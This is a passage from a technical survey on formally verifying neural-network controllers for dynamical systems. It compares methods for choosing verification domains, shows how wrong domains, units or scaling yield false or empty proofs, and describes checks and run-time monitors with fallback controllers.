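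They train the controller together with a neural V, which should rise from near 0 at the equilibrium to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. At regular intervals, the algorithm updates the box:

1. It samples states that the current V places inside the region of attraction.
2. It simulates the closed loop from each sample and keeps the trajectories that converge.
3. For each state variable, it finds the smallest and largest values along those trajectories and uses them as the new sides of the box.
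4. It enlarges the box by a fixed factor. Without this step, the box could never grow in a system whose trajectories all move straight towards the equilibrium.

If no trajectory converges for many rounds, the researchers enlarge the box by hand.

A tanh keeps the controller's output within the actuator limits, so the control range stays valid however far the box grows.

The table shows the boxes from example runs and the average size of the resulting sets over five runs. The best earlier result is the largest average among the methods that Li and colleagues reran.

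| System | Starting half-widths | Final half-widths | Volume of the set | Best earlier volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1, 1 | 27.6, 9.6 | 303 | 130 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 1, 2 | 27.6, 69.6 | 1,169 | 306 |
| Cart-pole | 0.4 for all four | 4.8, 3.6, 13.2, 13.2 | 306 | 0.93 |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.3, 0.3, 0.63, 1.6, 1.6, 1.2 | 12, 13.2, 12, 19.2, 20.4, 88.8 | 6.6 million | 45 |

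The sets for the first three systems are formally verified. The quadrotor's set was only tested by a search for counterexamples, which found none, so the largest gain, a factor of about 150,000, is unproven.

The paper doesn't include a run with a fixed box, so it doesn't measure the effect of the expansion directly. However, the earlier methods confined the quadrotor to a box with a volume of about 2,700. Certifying that entire box would have produced a set only about 60 times as large as the best earlier one, so the remaining increase of about 2,400-fold required a larger box.

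Larger boxes make training harder because the region of attraction fills less of them. The cart-pole's region occupies less than 1 per cent of its final box, so random samples almost always fall outside it. Li and colleagues therefore use gradient steps to find training states on both sides of the region's estimated edge. When they used random sampling instead, none of their cart-pole or quadrotor controllers passed even the weakest test, which requires simulated trajectories to converge.

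Verification also becomes harder. The systems with two state variables took about 4 seconds each, but the cart-pole took 21 hours. For the quadrotor, alpha-beta-CROWN took 58 hours to check only a thin band around the level V = 0.2. This proves that trajectories don't leave the set it encloses, but not that they converge. Yang and colleagues had proved convergence for a quadrotor in the much smaller box, although in discrete time, where the verifier doesn't have to bound the derivatives of V.

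The growing box is computed from the model, which may not describe the real machine that far from the equilibrium. The quadrotor's final box includes rotation at 88.8 radians per second, or about 14 turns per second, but the model leaves out air resistance. The pendulum's box includes angles more than four full turns from upright. If the angle sensor doesn't count turns, much of the added area repeats positions that a smaller box already covered.

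### Local sector bounds

In *Stability Analysis Using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Yin, Seiler and Arcak derive the region of states from an interval that the user chooses for the inputs to the first layer's neurons.

The method bounds each neuron's activation function by a *sector*, the area between two lines that meet at the equilibrium. For tanh with an input v between −r and r, the lines have slopes tanh(r)/r and 1. If v could be any real number, the lower slope would have to be 0. Because both lines pass through the origin, the bounds are exact at the equilibrium. A linear relaxation with a constant error is not exact there, so it can show that the state comes close to the equilibrium but not that it converges to it.

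A small example shows what the interval determines:

x(t+1) = 1.4 · x(t) + u(t),  u(t) = −0.5 · tanh(2x(t))

The neuron's input is v = 2x, so v is within ±r when x is within ±r/2. For these states, the controller outputs −s · x for some s between tanh(r)/r and 1, and each step multiplies the state by 1.4 − s. The proof succeeds if this factor is always below 1.

| Interval for v | Smallest s | Largest factor per step | Certified states |
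|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.76 | 0.64 | ±0.5 |
| ±2 | 0.48 | 0.92 | ±1 |
| ±2.4 | 0.41 | 0.99 | ±1.2 |
| ±3 | 0.33 | 1.07 | None |
| Unbounded | 0 | 1.4 | None |

The true region of attraction is about ±1.23. Widening the interval from ±1 to ±2.4 more than doubles the certified set, but at ±3 the proof fails for every state, including those near zero that it covered before. The bound has to hold over the whole interval, and at its ends the controller is too weak to bring the state back. A user would therefore try several intervals and keep the largest certified set.

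With several state variables, the interval chosen for each first-layer neuron's input limits the states to a strip, and the certified level set has to fit inside all the strips. Suppose the level set is a disc and one neuron has the weights 3 and 4. Its input can reach five times the disc's radius, so an interval of ±1 limits the radius to 0.2. A single neuron with large weights can therefore determine the size of the set. In deeper networks, the chosen intervals also determine the input intervals of all later layers, and hence their sectors.

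The search for V becomes a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation problem with constraints on matrices. According to the tutorial, such methods typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

### Taking the region from a proof about the plant

A verifier can also take its region from an existing proof about the plant. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies the control inputs allowed in each state. The method requires an existing proof that every controller obeying this rule is safe. Such proofs use *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for systems that combine control decisions with differential equations, and they supply an invariant set.

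It remains only to check that the network outputs a permitted control input for every state in the invariant. If it does, the closed loop is safe for unlimited time. The network verifier doesn't have to compute the plant's motion, because the earlier proof covers it.

In cruise control, for example, suppose a car is p metres behind another, closes the gap at v metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It can avoid a collision if p > v²/10, and this condition defines the invariant. At v = 10, the gap has to exceed 10 metres. With a gap of 8 metres, a collision is unavoidable whatever the network outputs, so the verifier doesn't check the output there.

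If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and the gap is 12 metres, the car may coast, because the gap will still be 11 metres at the next decision. At 10.5 metres, coasting would reduce the gap to 9.5 metres and leave the invariant, so the verifier checks that the network brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared or harder.

The edge of this invariant is curved, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. N³V, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, bounds the curves with OVERT's lines, divides the states into pieces with straight edges, and passes these to an ordinary network verifier. It then tests any apparent counterexample against the original curved constraints. A ReLU network is linear in a small region around each counterexample, so this exact test involves only a few variables.

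### What the case studies found

The main case study by Teuber and colleagues is a family of networks, each with 270 ReLU neurons, that advise pilots on avoiding another aircraft. The ARCH-COMP benchmark on the same subject covers ten steps starting from a few climb rates. Teuber and colleagues set no time limit and considered all relative heights up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft would come too close. They took the control envelope and the invariant from earlier work on a collision-avoidance system, and assumed that the other aircraft flies level.

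Each previous advisory has its own network. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were proved safe, in about 20 minutes each. The networks for the other six advisories were unsafe, and N³V listed between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions for each. In one counterexample, the network first advises a climb and then a descent, and the aircraft come too close six seconds later.

One of the two proofs needed the exact test, because the linear bounds alone produced spurious counterexamples. Both proofs also assume level flight. When the researchers let the other aircraft climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

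Teuber and colleagues also studied cruise control, where N³V took between 47 and 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its counterexamples. In the third study, a network steered a Zeppelin through random gusts of wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis showed it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### What the user has to supply

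Instead of choosing a box, the user has the harder task of supplying a control envelope with a completed safety proof. The proof can come from the literature or from a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X, and it has to describe the real plant correctly. N³V also requires a range for every input and output of the network, and so far it handles only ReLU networks. The user may restrict the states to those covered in training.

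The network has to satisfy the envelope at every state in the invariant, including states that it would never reach by itself. A safe network can fail this check, because the envelope may forbid safe inputs that its proof doesn't cover. In the cruise-control example, an envelope proved for weaker brakes would require a longer gap and could reject a network that never causes a collision.

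## What a proof shows when the domain is wrong

A domain that is too narrow may lead a verifier to certify an unsafe network. This can do more harm than bounds that are too loose, which may keep the verifier from proving that a safe network is safe. In that case, the engineer loses time and may not get a proof.

Take a plant with one state variable and a controller that pushes it the wrong way:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t),  u(t) = 2 · x(t),  x(0) in [0, 1]

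States of 2.5 and above are unsafe. The closed loop triples the state at each step, so a start at x = 1 leads to 3. Suppose the user believes the control input never exceeds 1 and adds the constraint u ≤ 1. The solver must also satisfy u = 2x, and it can't satisfy both when x is above 0.5. It therefore discards every start above 0.5, finds a largest next state of 1.5, and reports the system as safe.

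The constraint removes the start at x = 1 from the problem. If the motor really had a limit of 1 and the model clipped the control at that limit, this start would remain and lead to 2.

A verifier that treats u as an independent interval also gives a false proof, although it computes a different number:

| Assumed control range | Largest next state with u = 2x encoded | Largest next state with u independent |
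|---|---|---|
| [0, 1], too narrow | 1.5 | 2 |
| [0, 2], exact | 3 | 3 |
| [0, 10], too wide | 3 | 11 |

With the exact encoding, the wide range at most increases solving time. If u is treated as an independent variable, the wide range gives an upper bound of 11 on the next state, so the verifier can't prove that the next state stays below 4, even though it does.

The asymmetry comes from how these proofs work. In the feasibility queries of Sidrane and colleagues, for example, the solver must show that no trajectory meets all the constraints while violating the property, and every extra constraint makes that easier. An approximation domain that is too narrow has the same effect, because bounds used outside their interval can exclude the plant's real motion.

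If the range is too narrow, a "safe" verdict is unreliable because the solver may miss violations outside it. Any violation it does find is still real, provided that the plant and the network are encoded exactly. A range that is too wide can make an "unsafe" verdict unreliable, because the violation may lie outside the real operating range. When the proof must show that a suitable input exists, as with a control barrier function, overstated actuator limits can instead produce a false proof, because the input may be one the actuator can't deliver.

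### Empty proofs

If the user had added u ≤ −1 instead, no starting point in [0, 1] would satisfy the constraints. The solver would find no violation because there would be no trajectories to examine, so the property would be *vacuously true*.

If the code used the regions as printed in FABRIC's appendix, the proof for the unicycle problem would be empty, because the avoid check would pass with any controller. The car starts at a speed of about 1.5, but the printed operating domain D limits speed to 1. The backward search for states that lead to the obstacle considers only states in D, so every state it returns is too slow to be in the initial set.

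The bound may be a misprint. The error is more likely to be in D than in the initial set, because Sasaki and colleagues give the same initial speeds for the competition, as does the working code in JuliaReach's documentation. FABRIC's forerunner, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, doesn't resolve this because it defines the system without an operating domain.

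Even if the experiments did use this bound, FABRIC's avoid check would still be partly meaningful, because it relies on backward sets only for the last three of the 50 steps. The car has to slow down to reach its goal, so its speed is probably within [−1, 1] by then. The backward sets would still exclude any faster cars.

A purely backward proof that the car reaches its goal would fail under the same bound, because no inner set within D could contain the initial set. When an avoid proof succeeds instantly but a reach proof can't succeed, it's a sign that the regions don't fit together.

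### A rule that never applies

A wrong unit can make part of a model empty in the same way. In the competition's aircraft benchmark, nine networks advise a pilot on avoiding another aircraft. Sasaki and colleagues print the stronger advisories in feet per second, such as "climb at least 1500 ft/s", a speed faster than sound. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) gives the same advisories in feet per minute, as do Teuber and colleagues, so the correct threshold for this advisory is 25 feet per second.

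The benchmark lets the pilot stop accelerating once the aircraft complies with a repeated advisory. The largest permitted acceleration, a third of gravity, can change the climb rate by at most about 107 feet per second over the ten steps. No aircraft in the benchmark comes close to the threshold of 1,500, so the rule never applies to the six stronger advisories. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) uses the same threshold and notes that the aircraft never complies with these six advisories within the domain, which the wrong unit would explain.

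The published verdicts probably hold despite the error. Suppose the networks advise a 1,500 climb at every step and the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, about 9.4 feet per second squared. From a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft come closest after two steps, when they are at least 102 feet apart vertically. From 25.5 feet per second, the distance can fall to 95 feet, below the 100-foot limit. Both results match CORA's verdicts, and in both cases the closest approach comes before the climb rate reaches 25 feet per second. The difference appears later, and after ten steps the aircraft that started at 22.5 has gained about 245 feet under the printed rule but about 170 under the correct one.

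### When the deployed controller differs

A network file may contain only part of the controller. In the unicycle benchmark, the user has to subtract 20 from each of the network's two outputs to get the control inputs. For TORA, the user has to subtract 10 from one controller's output and multiply the outputs of the other two by 11. JuliaReach sets the unicycle's −20 offset in the verification script.

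Loading the file without that setting changes how the car behaves. According to JuliaReach, the unicycle network's output layer also applies ReLU, so its raw outputs are never negative. Without the subtraction, the car couldn't brake, and an acceleration that should be zero would be 20. A proof that the car reaches its goal would fail, because the goal requires a speed of at most 0.3, and the engineer would look for the cause. But a proof that the car avoids an obstacle might succeed, because the car could miss the obstacle for reasons unrelated to the real controller.

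The docking benchmark prevents this by including the scaling in the network as linear layers, so every verifier that reads the file analyses the scaled controller. Hard clipping of the outputs was also replaced with a smooth tanh during training. The two functions differ most when the command equals the limit, where hard clipping passes the full command and tanh reduces it to 76 per cent. If the spacecraft's software still used hard clipping, the thrusters could push noticeably harder than in the proof.

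Swapped inputs are another possible mistake. JuliaReach's documentation describes the unicycle's x₃ as the velocity and x₄ as the steering angle. But the equations multiply x₄ by the cosine of x₃, so x₄ must be the speed. The proof isn't affected, because it uses the equations. But an engineer who connected the sensors according to the description would feed the network the wrong values. The starting values of 2.1 and 1.5 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both are plausible as an angle or a speed.

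Two systems can also have the same name but different inputs. The competition's collision-avoidance networks take three inputs, on the assumption that the other aircraft flies level. The networks in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also take the other aircraft's vertical speed as an input, so a proof about the three-input networks doesn't apply to them.

A proof can also assume the wrong timing for the controller. The immrax tool supports only controllers that react continuously, so it analyses each competition benchmark as if the network updated its output at every instant, although the benchmark networks hold their output for up to a second. This difference can affect stability. For a plant whose state x changes at the rate u, with u = −3x, a controller that reacts continuously brings the state smoothly to zero. If the controller updates only once per second, x becomes x − 3x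 = −2x after each second, and the state grows without limit. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that real controllers match neither model exactly, because their update frequency fluctuates slightly.

For the taxiing aircraft, the domain also includes the two noise variables of the network that stands in for the camera, each between −0.8 and 0.8. If the real camera delivers an image that the network can't produce from any combination of state and noise, such as one with glare on the lens, the proof doesn't cover the resulting steering command.

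### Plant models with limits of their own

The plant equations may be valid over only part of the domain. The competition's airplane and quadrotor models contain the tangent of the pitch angle and divide by its cosine, so they are undefined when the vehicle points straight up or down. An operating domain that allowed every pitch angle would include these states, but the error would probably be easy to notice here because the bounds would become infinite.

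A restricted disturbance is harder to notice. The unicycle benchmark adds an error of up to 0.0001 to the car's acceleration, and JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant for simplicity. The proof therefore covers every constant error of that size or smaller, but not one that varies over time. The restriction hardly matters here, because the error can change the speed by at most 0.001 in ten seconds. It could matter a great deal for strong winds, since a gust that changes direction at the worst moment can do more damage than a steady wind.

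Error bounds on the network can also fail in only part of the domain. When ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues checked the error intervals for the taxiing aircraft, they got no answer for most cells. Of the rest, only a few had outputs outside the interval, so a spot check could easily have missed them.

### Checks before trusting a proof

The easiest check is whether the regions are nested, which immediately shows that the unicycle's printed domain is wrong. The check should also compare each computed set with the region over which the verifier built its bounds.

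The user can also check with a solver whether the constraints have removed any starting states. Before adding the unsafe condition, the user computes the smallest and largest value of each initial state variable under the constraints. These should match the bounds of the initial set. In the example with u ≤ 1, the largest possible start is 0.5 instead of 1. Checking only whether a solution exists would miss this, because a start at 0.25 satisfies every constraint. A gap in the middle of the set can leave the bounds unchanged, so this check can't replace the others.

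Simulation can find such gaps, especially if the user checks the trajectories against the computed sets as well as the unsafe region. In the example, a random start reaches the unsafe region in one step only if it is above 0.833, so ten random runs all miss the region about 16 per cent of the time. But every start above 0.5 ends outside the computed set, whose upper limit is 1.5, so the chance that all ten runs end inside the set is about one in a thousand. Any simulated state outside the computed set shows that something is wrong, even if the state is safe. This comparison also exposed the invalid sets that NNV produced for the pendulum.

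It helps to add corners to the random starts because extreme behaviour often begins there, and a simulation from the corner x = 1 shows the error immediately. Six of the quadrotor's twelve state variables start in an interval and the rest start at zero, so its initial set has only 64 corners. Simulation is usually quick compared with the proof. In JuliaReach's published run of the unicycle benchmark, the proof took 7.1 seconds and simulating five trajectories took 0.6 seconds, though none of the five were chosen to start at a corner.

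The simulation should run the deployed controller with that controller's own scaling and units. If the simulation copies the −20 from the verification script, it can't show that the vehicle's software omits the subtraction.

When a verifier reports a violation, the user can replay it on the exact model. For the pendulum with a free torque, this would show that the controller outputs −2 where the reported violation requires 2, so the fix is tighter bounds or a link between state and torque. On most competition benchmarks, CORA instead simulates random runs first and, if one violates the specification, confirms it by reachability analysis, because simulations also have numerical errors. Replaying counterexamples can't reveal that a domain is too narrow if the domain excludes them all.

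An assumed control range needs an independent check. For the example controller, interval arithmetic over [0, 1] gives [0, 2], which exceeds the assumed bound u ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic can overestimate, so a wider computed range doesn't always prove the assumption wrong, but a single actual output outside the assumed range does, and this controller produces one at x = 1. The proof requires this check for every region over which it uses the range.

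### Monitoring the domain during operation

None of these checks can guarantee that the real system stays where the model predicts. A *run-time monitor* tracks the measured state during operation and switches to a simpler fallback controller if the state leaves the verified region. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues mention a related idea, the *safety shield*, which intervenes when the network's output would lead to an unsafe state.

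For a forward proof with boxes, a monitor can simply store the box for each step and check the state against it. For TORA's 20 steps and four variables, this takes 160 stored numbers and eight comparisons per step. These boxes are a better test than the operating domain, which is far larger. The proof rules out leaving them, so a state outside its box is evidence that the plant, the controller or the starting state differs from the model. The monitor can check the control input the same way, which would catch the missing −20 at the first update.

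The monitor has to act while the fallback controller can still save the system. The competition's cart can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, its controller has a delay of 0.02 seconds, and its rail ends at 0.5 metres. At 1 metre per second, the cart needs 0.25 metres to stop and travels another 0.02 metres during the delay, so the monitor must hand over before the cart passes 0.23 metres. At half that speed, it can wait until about 0.43 metres. Braking hard may also let the pole fall over, so the fallback gives up the original task.

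The fallback therefore needs its own proof, covering every state in which it might take over. The proof must also allow for measurement error. If the position sensor can be wrong by 0.02 metres, the monitor has to switch to the fallback 0.02 metres earlier.

The taxiing aircraft results suggest how often such a monitor would let the network steer, although ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues measured verification rather than a working monitor. Suppose the network may steer only from cells that passed their runway check. With one control update per second, it could steer in 90 per cent of the cells, but with 100 updates per second no cell passed, so the fallback would always be in control. The cells that failed are undecided, not known to be unsafe, so many of these handovers would be unnecessary.

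A more basic limit is that a monitor relying on the network's estimates would be wrong whenever the network was. This aircraft's network estimates the distance from the centre line and the heading error from the camera image, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. If the aircraft were at the runway's edge but the network estimated that it was near the centre line, the monitor would report a state well inside the domain. The monitor needs a separate measurement of the position, for example from satellite navigation.

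The table lists the four regions and the actuator limits, and shows what happens when each is set incorrectly. The entries for the actuator limits compare the model's limits with the hardware's.

| Region | If it is too small | If it is too large | How to detect the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial set | The proof is valid but omits real starting states | The proof may fail because of starts that never occur | Compare it with recorded starting states |
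| Operating domain | A backward proof can miss dangerous states or be empty | The first bounds are loose and the search takes longer | Check that it contains the initial set and all forward sets |
| Approximation domain | The bounds can exclude real motion and give a false proof | The bounds are loose and may cause spurious counterexamples | Check that it contains each computed set; compare simulations with the sets |
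| Control range | The solver can discard real behaviour and give a false proof | The computed sets may grow and the proof may fail | Recompute it from the network; look for outputs outside it |
| Actuator limits in the model | The proof can miss strong inputs that the hardware applies | The proof can rely on inputs that the hardware can't supply | Compare them with measurements of the actuator |
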